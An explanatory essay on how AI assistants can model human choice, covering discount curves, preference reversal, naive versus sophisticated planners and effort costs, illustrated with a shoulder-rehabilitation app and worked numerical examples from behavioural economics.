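# Short-sightedness and effort costs in models of people for human-AI interaction, and what behavioural economics shows about them

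## Why a machine that helps people needs a model of how they choose

An AI system that advises, reminds or coaches people relies on some assumption about how people choose, which computer scientists call a human model. The model may be a few explicit equations, or it may be implicit in a training method. Many human models borrow two ideas from behavioural economics, the study of how people's choices depart from textbook rationality. The first is discounting, or giving later outcomes less weight than present ones. People are short-sighted when those weights fall steeply with delay. The second is effort cost, which means that physical or mental work feels bad while people are doing it.

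A patient tells his physiotherapist that he wants his injured shoulder to heal, but he keeps skipping his exercises. *Tele-Rehabilitation and Tele-Diagnostics in Shoulder Disorders*, a review of remote care, cites estimates that 30 to 65% of patients with muscle and joint conditions don't complete their prescribed exercises. An app on the patient's phone records only the missed sessions, which have at least three possible explanations. He may not care much about the shoulder, in which case the app should probably leave him alone. He may care but find the exercises too unpleasant, in which case he needs an easier routine. Or he may find the exercises bearable but give too little weight to a benefit that is months away, in which case he needs something that makes it feel closer.

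### The patient as a decision problem

The example comes from Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks*. A task is "frictionful" if progress takes long effort with little immediate reward. They describe the patient with a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical model of choices made in sequence. An MDP has states (how strong the shoulder is now, plus one state for "healed" and one for "gave up"), actions (exercise or skip), and transition probabilities (how likely a session is to strengthen the joint, or a skipped one to lose ground). It also has rewards, which are negative numbers for things that are bad for the patient, such as the burden of a session, and positive numbers for good things, such as a healed shoulder. The last part is the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and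 1. Each step of delay multiplies the weight of a reward by γ, so a lower γ means a more short-sighted patient.

A rule that says which action the patient takes in each state is a policy. The best policy picks, in every state, the action with the highest reward now plus discounted value later:

V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ · E V(s′) ]

Here V(s) is the value of being in state s, r(s, a) is the immediate reward for taking action a in that state, and E V(s′) is the expected value of the next state.

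A simple example with invented numbers shows how the three readings differ. Suppose one hard session today would heal a shoulder ten weeks from now, and skipping it is worth zero. The session is then worth γ¹⁰ times the value of a healed shoulder, minus the burden of doing it.

| Patient | Value of healed shoulder | Burden of session | γ per week | Worth of exercising today | Same, with burden cut by 0.75 |
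|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercises | 10 | 2 | 0.9 | +1.49 | +2.24 |
| Cares little | 2 | 2 | 0.9 | −1.30 | −0.55 |
| Finds it too unpleasant | 10 | 4 | 0.9 | −0.51 | +0.24 |
| Short-sighted | 10 | 2 | 0.8 | −0.93 | −0.18 |

The bottom three patients all skip their sessions, so their attendance records look identical. A slightly easier routine gets only one of them to exercise. The short-sighted patient would exercise if his γ rose to 0.9. To try to raise it, Nofshin and colleagues suggest "episodic future thinking", in which a person is guided to imagine a future event as if it were happening now. To address the burden, they mention badges, motivational messages and cash.

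The assistant also needs its own discount factor. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023), a guide to building AI that owes its users legal duties of loyalty and care, lists whether and how much to discount future rewards among the questions a designer must answer. An assistant that used the short-sighted patient's 0.8 would get −0.93 and advise him to stay on the sofa. It needs his γ to predict what he will do and a different one to help him, and someone has to justify the difference.

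### Why random error is not enough

Most systems that learn from human behaviour use a simpler account of human failings. They make the convenient assumption that people are noisily rational, also called Boltzmann rationality, which means that people pick better actions more often and make random errors less often as the stakes grow. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(α × value), so a person chooses at random when α = 0 and gets closer to always taking the best action as α grows. (Many papers call this parameter β, which economists use for present bias.) *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the standard model in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that trains chatbots on people's comparisons between answers. The noise level there is usually one fixed constant, which treats every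 departure from good judgment as the same kind of random error.

With two options the formula reduces to

P(exercise) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α · d)),

where d is how much better exercising is than skipping. If d is positive, this probability is above one half at every noise level. Noise can drag a person down to a coin flip and no further. Now give the assistant a patient who skips ten sessions in a row, and let it assume, as in the top row of the table, that exercising is worth 1.49 to him. With α = 1 he should exercise 82% of the time, and ten straight misses have a probability of about 1 in 23 million. Turning the noise all the way up improves that to 1 in 1,024. Making d negative, which means deciding that he would rather not exercise, can bring it close to certainty. So with γ and the burden held fixed, the arithmetic pushes the assistant towards the conclusion that he doesn't want a healed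 shoulder very much.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of a person who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what the person values.

The noise model also treats each error as independent of the last. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, describe a commuter who takes route A four days running although route B is shorter. If the rewards are known, the noise model still predicts route B on day five. The paper instead spreads the probability over whole policies, so four days on route A count as evidence that this commuter has an "always A" policy. In a cooking game, this predicted real players far better than the usual noise model. It would also soon predict that the shoulder patient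 skips, but it would not show why, and the choice of help depends on the reason.

Adjusting the noise level helps only partly. Horter and colleagues use a language model to estimate how likely each human comparison is to reflect a cognitive bias, and treat the suspect ones as noisier so that they count for less in training. That is sensible when plenty of unbiased comparisons remain. But the assistant has only skipped sessions to learn from in the shoulder patient's case, and discounting them all leaves it with no evidence. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) fitted the noise level to simulated people with known biases and found that this helped, but could not always capture systematically biased behaviour.

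A model can include both noise and discounting. Evans and colleagues keep the exponential formula but change its inputs, so their simulated people choose noisily among values they have already discounted.

### Two uses for the model

Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, distinguish forward models, which predict what people will do given their goals and beliefs, from inverse models, which infer what people wanted from what they did. An assistant may need both. It infers goals by running a model of the person's choices backwards, which is called inverse reinforcement learning when the result is a set of rewards. It plans an intervention (a reminder, a reward, a lighter task) by running the model forwards to predict what the person would do with and without the help.

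Inferring people's goals from their behaviour depends almost entirely on the model of their mistakes, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls "the main affair". With only a perfectly accurate prediction of a person, a machine can imitate that person but do no better. To do better, it must know which parts of the behaviour to treat as errors, and it can't learn this from accurate prediction alone. Christiano doubts that anyone can write down such a model for people in general because, in his view, humans are not simply rational agents with some noise added. His objection applies to models of short-sightedness and effort costs as much as to any others, but it is weaker in a narrow domain like shoulder exercises, where the patient has said what he wants.

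In planning, a machine needs the model to choose the right time to help and the right kind of help. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) lists the options for a personal assistant as staying silent, informing, reminding, challenging, protecting, executing and escalating. Too little intervention leaves the user without support, while too much becomes intrusive or paternalistic, or makes the user dependent.

A mistake in the model can make it useless for one purpose and barely affect the other. In the table's example, if the app can make the session a full unit easier, the patient who finds it too unpleasant now exercises (+0.49), and the short-sighted patient just barely does too (+0.07). An app that confuses these two patients is wrong about their psychology but still gives the right help. If it confuses either of them with the patient who cares little, it is wrong about the patient's goal.

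### The argument in four premises

The case for building short-sightedness and effort cost into human models runs like this:

1. People fall short of goals that they themselves endorse.
2. The shortfall is systematic.
3. Steep discounting and effort cost explain it, with few parameters that a human expert can read.
4. A machine that plans with those parameters helps people more than a machine that plans without them.

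Each of these needs a different kind of evidence, and support for one does not carry over to the next.

To show that people fall short of their own goals, a researcher has to record the goal first and the behaviour later, and check that nothing relevant changed in between. There is a lot of evidence on exercise. *There remains a significant intention-behavior gap in physical activity* (Jackson, 2023) reports on a meta-analysis that put the gap between intending and doing at 47.6%. *Inconsistency between words and deeds* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2025) pooled 92 studies with 47,548 participants and found a correlation of 0.41 between intending to exercise and exercising, so intention accounts for about 17% of the variation in behaviour. In experiments, medium-to-large changes in people's intentions produce only small-to-medium changes in what they do, according to the review *Understanding the intention-behavior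 gap*. This evidence is weaker on whether people endorse the goals they report, because ticking a box about one's intentions takes little effort. Nor is every missed session a failure, since someone may have skipped it to look after a sick child. In a study of chronic shoulder pain described in the tele-rehabilitation review, fewer than half the patients kept to their exercise booklet, and the barriers they named most often were pain, lack of time and competing commitments.

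Calling these failures systematic is a stronger claim. It means that they go mostly in one direction, recur in the same situations and happen predictably as the unpleasant moment gets close. Testing this takes repeated choices by the same person, ideally the same choice posed well in advance and again on the day. The exercise surveys give a hint, since Jackson also reports that very few people who didn't intend to exercise were active. If slips were pure chance, one might expect more of these people to end up exercising. But the noise model could still explain the difference if people who intend to exercise are close to indifferent while those who don't are firmly against it, and surveys of this kind can't settle whether that is so.

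Factors other than short-sightedness and effort costs may explain why people fail to do what they intend. *From Intention to Enactment*, a 2026 study that followed Chinese undergraduates over three waves, found that more than a third of those who intended to exercise regularly did not report doing so. Those who did report it had more concrete plans, stronger habits and stronger intentions. Planning and habit are neither discount factors nor effort costs, although a habit may work partly by making exercise feel less effortful. A fair test would fit the competing models to the same people and compare their predictions on choices left out of the fitting. It would also check whether a person's discount factor, γ, estimated from one task carries over to another. Ideally, it would also change only the effort required and check whether behaviour changes by the predicted amount.

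The main reason to use a model with few parameters, rather than a neural network that learns the behaviour directly, is that it needs less data. Ho and Griffiths describe a series of contests to predict how people choose between gambles. With 90 pairs of gambles to learn from, psychological models tended to beat off-the-shelf machine learning. With 210, fairly generic machine learning did better. With about 10,000, an unconstrained neural network beat every existing theory, but a mixture of the classic theories matched it using far less data. These results may not fully apply to exercise plans. Still, Nofshin and colleagues expect tens to hundreds of interactions with each person, whereas online learning algorithms in robotics use thousands, and a patient may quit before an algorithm that learns slowly has learned anything. *Human Models for Planning Behavioral Interventions with Reinforcement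 Learning* (Nofshin, 2025) gives another reason to use small models: behavioural scientists can inspect them to learn which help works for whom.

The convincing test of whether the machine helps people better is a randomised trial with real patients, in which some get an assistant that plans with a discount factor (γ) and burden and others get one that doesn't. The trial would measure how many patients reach the goal they set themselves, how often the assistant stays silent when help is needed, and how often it steps in unnecessarily. Nofshin and colleagues ran their comparison on simulated people. Their planner learned fastest when the simulated people matched its assumptions, and it held up fairly well under mild mismatches. Such simulations can show that the planning works, but not that real patients choose the way the model assumes, and Nofshin and colleagues say that their human model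 is not psychologically verified.

### From Strotz to machine learning

Economists and psychologists studied short-sighted choice long before machine-learning researchers did. The economist Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, found that a person who makes the best plan today will generally not stick to it later, even if nothing unexpected happens. A person who foresees this can either bind himself in advance or settle for a plan that he will actually follow. Ainslie (1975), in *Specious Reward*, addressed the question in psychology with a theory of impulsiveness, and credited Strotz with a curve on which value drops fast over short delays and slowly over long ones. Laibson (1996), in *Hyperbolic Discount Functions, Undersaving, and Savings Policy*, drew on Ainslie's later work for the shape of that curve and used it in a model of saving. His *Golden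 Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997) then explained why such a saver might want money locked away. From the mid-2010s, machine-learning researchers, including Evans and colleagues, used the curve to infer what people want, and work on steering short-sighted people continues in *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (2026). Nofshin and colleagues, however, give their patient a constant discount rate, and Strotz proved that a person who discounts at a constant rate never departs from the plan, however steep the rate. With γ = 0.8 the patient skips today's session, but he would also have planned, weeks ago, to skip it. Modelling a patient who sincerely resolves on Sunday to exercise on Monday, and then doesn't, requires a discount curve of another shape.

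## Discount curves, planning horizons and what people foresee of themselves

A discount function, written d(t), is the weight a person gives now to something that happens after a delay of t steps. The present always has weight d(0) = 1. Four shapes are common in models of people:

- exponential: d(t) = γᵗ
- hyperbolic: d(t) = 1 / (1 + kt)
- quasi-hyperbolic: d(t) = β · δᵗ for every t after the present
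- cut-off horizon: d(t) = 1 up to t = n, and 0 after that

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) defines all of these except the quasi-hyperbolic one. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) takes that one from a 1968 paper by Phelps and Pollak.

The curves differ in how much weight a reward loses with each further step of delay. On an exponential curve with γ = 0.9, every step removes a tenth of the remaining weight. On a hyperbolic curve with k = 1, the first step removes half, the second a third, and the step from 30 to 31 only about 3%. The quasi-hyperbolic curve multiplies the weight of all future rewards by β, and also by δ for each step of delay. Setting β = 1 leaves an ordinary exponential. With a cut-off horizon, rewards keep their full weight up to the horizon and have none beyond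 it.

In everyday speech, we call people short-sighted if they have a low γ, a short planning horizon or hyperbolic discounting. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulates these as three separate failings, and three questions about money show why. The numbers in brackets are what each option is worth to the person today.

| Choice | Steadily impatient (γ = 0.9 per day) | Present-biased (β = 0.5, δ = 1) | Hyperbolic (k = 1 per day) | Plans 7 days ahead |
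|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 now or $110 tomorrow | Takes $100 (100 against 99) | Takes $100 (100 against 55) | Takes $100 (100 against 55) | Waits (100 against 110) |
| $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 | Takes $100 (4.24 against 4.20) | Waits (50 against 55) | Waits (3.23 against 3.44) | Indifferent (0 against 0) |
| $100 now or $1,000 in 8 days | Waits (100 against 430) | Waits (100 against 500) | Waits (100 against 111) | Takes $100 (100 against 0) |

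A steadily impatient person choosing between an earlier and a later payment makes the same choice when both dates are a month later, but a present-biased person does not. A shallow planner will wait a week for one extra dollar but won't wait eight days for any amount.

The table doesn't separate the present-biased person from the hyperbolic one, but a choice between $100 tomorrow and $110 the day after does. The present-biased person waits for the $110, because neither payment is immediate and he values the $100 at 50 and the $110 at 55. The hyperbolic person takes the $100, which he values at 50, over the $110, which he values at 36.67. If both payments are delayed equally, he still chooses the $100 until it is nine days away, when both are worth 10 to him. With longer delays, he waits for the $110.

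These people probably need different help from an assistant. Milestones a few days apart might help a shoulder patient who plans only a week ahead a lot, because they bring some of the benefit within his horizon. A present-biased patient might do better with a chance to commit in advance.

### Preference reversal

The hyperbolic column contains the example that Evans and colleagues use to explain time inconsistency. Today the person would rather have $110 after 31 days than $100 after 30. Thirty days later, he can have $100 now or $110 tomorrow, and he takes the $100. He has learned nothing new about the payments or himself, and only the delays have shrunk. From a month away, waiting the extra day reduces the weight on the payment by 3% but brings 10% more money, so he prefers to wait. Once the $100 is available immediately, waiting the extra day halves the weight, so he no longer does.

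People reverse their choices about work as well as money. O'Donoghue and Rabin ask the reader to imagine choosing, on 1 February, between seven hours of an unpleasant task on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. They suppose that almost everyone would pick the seven hours, but that when 1 April came, most people would put the work off until 15 April. If δ = 1, a person does this whenever 8β is less than 7, which means β below 0.875. The example relies on the reader's intuition rather than experimental evidence, but it describes the patient who resolves on Sunday to exercise on Monday and then doesn't.

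### Why only a constant rate is consistent

Strotz gave the example of a person who decides in 1956 how to divide his spending between 1957 and 1958. When 1957 arrives, he will confirm the decision only if the weight of 1958 relative to 1957 has not changed. That relative weight is d(2)/d(1) in 1956 and d(1)/d(0) in 1957, so the two ratios must be equal. The same holds for every other pair of neighbouring years, so the weight must be multiplied by the same number at each step, which gives the discount function γᵗ. Strotz called this the "harmony case". A person with any other discount function will face some choice on which he changes his mind only because time has passed.

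The proof concerns weights that depend on how far away a date is, which Strotz contrasts with weights that depend on the date itself. Someone may look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, and that reason applies equally in March and August. An app that detects a user's enthusiasm for a plan rising and falling would need to distinguish between these two kinds of weight before attributing the change to discounting.

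People's preferences can also become more patient over time. A short planning horizon can make people discover good plans late, whereas present bias makes them abandon such plans as the moment approaches. For example, a person who plans seven days ahead prefers $100 in seven days to $110 in eight, because the $110 lies beyond his horizon. A day later both payments are within it, and he prefers the $110.

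### What the other curves do to planning software

Most planning software depends on the Bellman equation, which is the formula for the shoulder patient's V(s), the value of being in state s. The equation lets the software compute the value of tomorrow's state once and then multiply it by γ, without recomputing the rewards that follow. This is valid only if every later reward shrinks by the same factor when it is valued from today instead of tomorrow.

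Under hyperbolic discounting, no single number can convert tomorrow's value into today's. With k = 1, rewards that arrive tomorrow, the day after and the day after that have weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 when judged tomorrow, but 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 when judged today. Moving from tomorrow's view to today's therefore multiplies the weights by different factors, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. The action that looks best tomorrow may then differ from the one that today's planner would choose for tomorrow.

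Evans and colleagues get round this by making the delay an extra input. Their program computes the value of each action for every combination of state and delay, and weights the action's immediate reward by 1/(1 + kd), where d is how far ahead the action lies. That works in small problems, but a task with 100 states and 70 days could need 7,000 entries for each action instead of 100. In tasks with no fixed end, the total value can also grow without limit. A reward of 1 every day forever is worth 10 in total at γ = 0.9, but 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … under a hyperbola with k = 1. Skalse and Abate therefore assume in most of their results that the task must end.

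Chan and colleagues keep a recursion by using a formula from Alexander and Brown, in which the value of a state is (r + V′)/(1 + kV′), where r is the immediate reward and V′ is the value of the next state. A single reward R, t steps away, is then worth R/(1 + kRt), which is a hyperbola. Because R multiplies k, a large reward loses a bigger share of its value than a small one over the same delay. Experiments usually find the opposite, as Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) note in *Why wait?*, their survey of discounting across several sciences. The formula also never produces the reversal between $100 and $110 that made the hyperbolic curve interesting, because each day of delay adds the same amount, k, to 1/V for both payments and leaves their order unchanged.

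The quasi-hyperbolic function is much easier to work with, since only its first step departs from exponential discounting. The software can solve an ordinary Bellman equation with δ for everything from tomorrow onwards, then choose the action today that maximises immediate reward plus βδ times the expected value of tomorrow. This gives the behaviour of a person who expects to follow today's plan.

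Many AI researchers avoid the problem by keeping the exponential discount factor γ. In *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions*, Moore, Nofshin and colleagues (2025) describe the behavioural evidence for hyperbolic discounting as overwhelming, but list seven works on human-AI interaction that use exponential discounting anyway. They attribute this to mathematical convenience, and ask whether a well-chosen γ can replace a person's hyperbolic discount rate k when the aim is only to decide when to intervene. It may, but a modeller who keeps γ should not expect the simulated person to break a resolution.

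### A discount rate needs a unit of time

A γ of 0.9 is only meaningful with a stated step length. A healed shoulder ten weeks from now keeps 35% of its value if a step is a week, but only 0.06% if a step is a day, which is too little to justify any exercise plan. A daily γ raised to the seventh power gives the weekly γ, and a daily k multiplied by seven gives the weekly k, so k = 1 per day is the same as k = 7 per week. Tannira and Bettencourt use the continuous rate −ln γ, which makes the unit harder to forget. For example, a γ of 0.9 with weekly steps is a rate of 0.105 per week.

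Papers often give a discount factor without saying how long a time step lasts. Chan and colleagues set γ = 0.99 in randomly generated decision problems whose steps have no particular length. At that value, a reward 69 steps away counts half as much as an immediate one. That delay is just over a minute if a step is a second, and about ten weeks if it is a day.

Whether a preference reverses can also depend on the time unit used for k. A hyperbolic discounter prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow only if k is above 0.1 per day. Someone with k = 1 per month has a daily k of about 0.03, values tomorrow's $110 at about $106 and waits. Two researchers could both report k = 1, one per day and the other per month, and disagree about whether the person would break a plan to wait for the $110.

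Converting β is harder still, because there is no formula for it. It marks the boundary between now and later, which the modeller sets by choosing the time step. With daily steps, tonight's exercises count as now and tomorrow's as later. With weekly steps, everything up to Sunday counts as now, so the model cannot represent a patient who puts off his exercises from Tuesday to Wednesday.

### Three ways to live with a change of mind

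When a person's discount function allows reversals, what he does also depends on what he expects of himself. Skalse and Abate show this with a gym example. A person can buy a membership (reward −1) or go home (0). If he buys it, he can then exercise (−16) or go home. If he exercises, he gets the benefits (30) one step later. He discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 per step.

Seen from the start, buying and then exercising is worth

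−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1,

which beats going home. Once he has the membership, exercising is worth

−16 + 30/2 = −1,

and going home is better. What happens next depends on which of three kinds of person he is.

A resolute person chooses the plan that looks best at the start and sticks to it. He buys the membership and exercises. A naive person works out the best plan again at each moment, takes its first step and assumes he will follow the rest. He buys the membership, then changes his mind and goes home without using it. A sophisticated person chooses the best action given what he will actually do later. He sees that he would never use the membership, so buying it would be worth −1 and not buying it 0, and he goes home without buying it.

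Under exponential discounting the three coincide, as Skalse and Abate prove. In the gym problem, a person with a γ of 0.59 or more buys a membership and exercises, while a less patient person stays at home. At γ = 0.55 he would exercise if someone gave him a membership, but he wouldn't pay for one. He wouldn't buy a membership and leave it unused at any γ, because that loses 1 for certain. An unused membership is therefore better evidence against exponential discounting than a missed workout, since an exponential model can't explain it without random error or a change of circumstances.

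In Evans and colleagues' program, naive and sophisticated people differ only in the delay they use when imagining their next choice. The naive person uses the delay as it looks from today, while the sophisticated person resets it to zero, because by then that choice will be in the present. Both use a delay of zero when they actually make the choice, so only the sophisticated person predicts it correctly.

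A resolute person may have to act differently in the same situation depending on how long ago he made his plan, so his policy must depend on the time as well as the state. Sophisticated people can disagree when two options tie, because how a person expects to break a later tie can change what he should do now. Skalse and Abate settle this by assuming that he chooses among tied options with equal probability. They leave open which type describes real people best, and prove limits on how much anyone can learn about such a person's rewards by watching him.

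### A report due in four weeks

O'Donoghue and Rabin's best-known example is about putting off work. A person has to write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and will miss that day's film. The films get better each week, so the cost of writing rises from 3 to 5, 8 and 13. The reward comes later and is the same whichever Saturday the person chooses. O'Donoghue and Rabin set δ = 1, and β = 0.5 for anyone with present bias.

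A person without present bias (β = 1) writes the report in week 1, when it costs least. The other two weigh a cost now against half of a later cost:

| Week | Cost of writing now | Naive person expects, if he waits | Sophisticated person expects, if he waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | To write in week 2, at 2.5, so he waits | To write in week 2, at 2.5, so he waits |
| 2 | 5 | To write in week 3, at 4, so he waits | To write in week 4, at 6.5, so he writes |
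| 3 | 8 | To write in week 4, at 6.5, so he waits | (He would wait, at 6.5) |
| 4 | 13 | He has to write | |

Every Saturday, the naive person intends to write the report the following week, and each delay looks reasonable to him. He ends up writing it at the last minute, at a loss of 13 when it could have been 3. The sophisticated person has the same bias but knows that he would put it off again in week 3, so he writes the report in week 2, his last good chance.

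A small present bias can cause a large loss. Suppose β is 0.9 and the cost of a job rises by 10% a week. A naive person always prefers to wait until next week, because he weighs next week's cost at 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 of today's. If the deadline is in week 20, he does the job then, at about six times its original cost. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove more generally that when costs are immediate, even a tiny present bias can severely hurt naive people, while sophisticated people lose only a little.

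O'Donoghue and Rabin reverse the example to show that self-knowledge can also leave a person worse off. Now the person has a coupon for one film, and the four weekly films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to him on the day he sees them. Present bias halves the value he puts on any later film. Someone without this bias waits for the Johnny Depp film, worth 13. The naive person intends to do the same, but in week 3 he gives in and sees the film worth 8, because 8 is more than half of 13. The sophisticated person knows he would give in then, so in week 2 he would take the film worth 5, because 5 is more than half of 8. Knowing that too, he takes the film worth 3 in week 1, because 3 is more than half of 5, and so sees the worst of the four.

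Foresight can also make people act too early. In another of their examples, someone has to write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday, and Saturday would be best. The sophisticated person writes it on Friday, because he expects that on Saturday he would put it off until Sunday.

Showing users their history of broken plans in an app is, in effect, an attempt to make naive people sophisticated. The model suggests this should help with physiotherapy, where the effort comes before the benefit. But it could lead someone saving up a treat or trying to stay off cigarettes to conclude that they will give in anyway and may as well do it now.

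The person's preferences in these examples change from week to week, so O'Donoghue and Rabin need a standard for saying that he is worse off. They use his preferences in an imaginary week 0, when he has nothing to decide and weighs all later weeks equally. People take a similar view when they tell a physiotherapist their goals. Other standards are possible, and this one usually favours the person when he makes a plan over the same person when he has to carry it out.

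### Where a hyperbola could come from

So far the curves have only described people's preferences. In 1998 the evolutionary theorist Peter Sozou derived the hyperbola from the risk that a promised reward disappears before it arrives. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* (Story, Moutoussis and Dolan, 2016) sets out the argument. If the risk per unit of time, called the hazard rate λ, is constant, the chance that the reward survives for a time t is e^(−λt). A person who cares only about the expected reward will then discount exponentially, with γ = e^(−λ).

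Now suppose he doesn't know λ. He thinks that low hazards are more likely than high ones, and gives λ the probability density (1/k)e^(−λ/k), which has mean k. To find the chance that the reward survives, he averages over all the possible hazards:

d(t) = ∫ e^(−λt) · (1/k) e^(−λ/k) dλ = (1/k) / (t + 1/k) = 1 / (1 + kt)

The result is exactly the hyperbola, with k as the average hazard. A simpler case shows why the curve flattens. Suppose a reward is equally likely to be fragile, with a 50% chance of surviving each day, or safe, with a 99% chance. Its chance of surviving the first day is 74.5%. If it is still there after ten days, it is almost certainly safe, and its chance of surviving the eleventh is 98.9%.

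Tannira and Bettencourt give a more general version. If the uncertainty about λ follows a gamma distribution with mean m and shape n, the discount function is (1 + mt/n)^(−n). This is the ordinary hyperbola when n = 1. As n grows, the person becomes surer of the hazard and the curve approaches an exponential.

A hyperbola is therefore an average of exponentials, so AI researchers can approximate it by solving the planning problem for many values of γ with ordinary software and averaging the answers, as Moore and colleagues describe. This is especially simple when k = 1, because every γ between 0 and 1 gets equal weight. But the software has to solve the problem again for each γ.

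The method is exact for a fixed plan but only approximate when choices remain. In the gym problem, buying and then exercising is worth 1 to the hyperbolic person. Averaging the best values for each γ makes buying worth 1.76, because the impatient exponential planners in the average all go home after buying while the patient ones exercise, and no single person can do both. The estimate still favours buying here, as a naive person would, but it could favour the wrong option when the values are closer.

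Story and colleagues show that other assumptions lead to the same formula. If a person could invest a reward r at simple interest k, it would grow to r(1 + kd) after a delay d, so a payment delayed by d is worth 1/(1 + kd) of its size today. Compound interest gives an exponential curve instead. The hyperbola also follows, with k = 1/m, if the person wants the most reward per unit of time and even an "immediate" reward takes a short time m to collect. So a measured k could be an average risk, an interest rate or the inverse of a handling time, and a researcher can't tell which from the curve alone.

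Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, point out a more serious gap in Sozou's account. It explains why someone answers differently today about near and far-off payments, but not why he would change his mind as time passes. If k = 1 per day, for example, he prefers $110 after 31 days to $100 after 30. If the payments are still on offer after 30 days, he has learned that the hazard is probably low, and his average estimate of it has fallen from 1 per day to 1/31. Tomorrow's $110 is now worth $106.56 to him, so he goes on waiting.

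Dasgupta and Maskin argue that he should even become more patient than he was at the start, but this depends on how the risk is set up. If one risk hangs over both payments, his preference for waiting is equally strong on day 0 and day 30, at about 6.6%. If each payment faces a separate risk, seeing both survive is stronger evidence of safety, so he does become more patient. In both cases, he never switches to the $100. A person can therefore have a hyperbolic curve and still be consistent, provided the curve comes from a risk that he learns about.

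Dasgupta and Maskin's own explanation relies on uncertainty about when a reward will arrive. A blackbird can wait by a raspberry bush or by a blackberry bush, whose fruit has more calories but will probably ripen later. Either bush might ripen early. At first the bird watches the blackberries, partly because of that chance. As time passes and nothing ripens, the chance of early fruit shrinks for both bushes, which reduces the expected value of waiting for the blackberries more because they have more calories. Eventually the bird moves to the raspberries, which are now nearly due. This looks like a preference reversal, but it is the right decision in the bird's usual surroundings.

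Preference reversal becomes a mistake only when an instinct suited to uncertain timing is applied to a reward with a fixed date. Dasgupta and Maskin find support in experiments where pigeons chose between a small early portion of food and a larger late one, and could switch later. Pecking a third key removed the option to switch. Few pigeons used this key at first, but many of those that had often switched to the early portion learned to peck it. This fits the theory well, although Dasgupta and Maskin simplify the findings and note that biologists know much about such reversals in only a few species.

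### When impatience makes sense

If discounting reflects risk, a steep discount rate may be good judgment. The short-sighted shoulder patient has a γ of 0.8 per week, which makes a session worth −0.93 to him. Suppose he discounts at that rate because he has noticed that his physically demanding job has a one-in-five chance each week of reinjuring the joint and undoing his progress. His chance of reaching a healed shoulder after ten weeks is then only 11%, and he is right to skip the session. An app that persuaded him to imagine his future more vividly would be talking him into a bad bet. It would do better to help him protect the shoulder at work.

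Tannira and Bettencourt make this case across biology, economics and machine learning with one rule, which is to wait while the reward's growth rate exceeds the discount rate and collect the reward when the two are equal. If the reward grows in proportion to time and the discount rate is 0.05, the best time to collect it is time 20. Someone following this rule will wait from time 15 to time 20 for a third more reward, but won't wait from time 20 to time 25 for a quarter more. An observer who ignored the sizes of the rewards might conclude that this person had become less patient, even though their discount rate hadn't changed.

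In general, slow growth in rewards and steep discounting produce the same choices. People should appear to discount food more steeply than money, because food spoils. People close to subsistence may look extremely impatient because they can give up very little now, however much they value the future. Story and colleagues add the cost of lost time. A lawyer paid by the hour might take a quick sandwich on a weekday and queue for a better lunch on a Saturday, while being equally patient on both days.

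Some direct evidence suggests that people treat delay as risk. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* splits Sozou's theory into two assumptions: people feel that the chance of getting a delayed reward falls along a hyperbola, and they value the reward at that chance times its size. Under the second assumption, disliking the wait itself doesn't lower the reward's value. Story and colleagues report that Takahashi and colleagues found support for the first assumption, and that people whose perceived chance of getting the reward fell faster with delay also discounted more steeply. This correlation can't show which causes which, since people who hate waiting for a reward may also persuade themselves that it's less likely to come.

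Tannira and Bettencourt say that death, the most obvious risk, would by itself produce discount rates one to two orders of magnitude below those observed in humans and animals. They try to explain the rest by lost opportunities, uncertain rewards combined with risk aversion, and closeness to subsistence. Their framework can account for steep discounting and for rates that decline with delay, but it does not derive the sharp quasi-hyperbolic drop between now and everything later, which makes the naive person put off his report every Saturday.

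## Effort costs and how they are measured

Someone who discounts the future has a reason to put off writing a report only if writing it also involves an immediate loss. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's example, the loss is a missed film, which the person could have enjoyed on his Saturday. An effort cost, or burden, is instead the drop in utility that comes from the physical or mental work itself while the person is doing it, so even someone with nothing else to do on Saturday would feel it.

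Effort cost is different from the value of lost time, which depends on what else the person could be doing and can be the same for an hour of hard exercises as for an hour in a waiting room. Fatigue is a rise in effort cost as work accumulates, so the twentieth repetition feels worse than the first. Discounting reduces the weight a person gives to a healed shoulder ten weeks away, but it doesn't change how unpleasant today's session is. Effort also differs from difficulty. Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau (2026), in *Why is cognitive effort experienced as costly?*, point out that a degraded image can be hard to make out without taking much effort.

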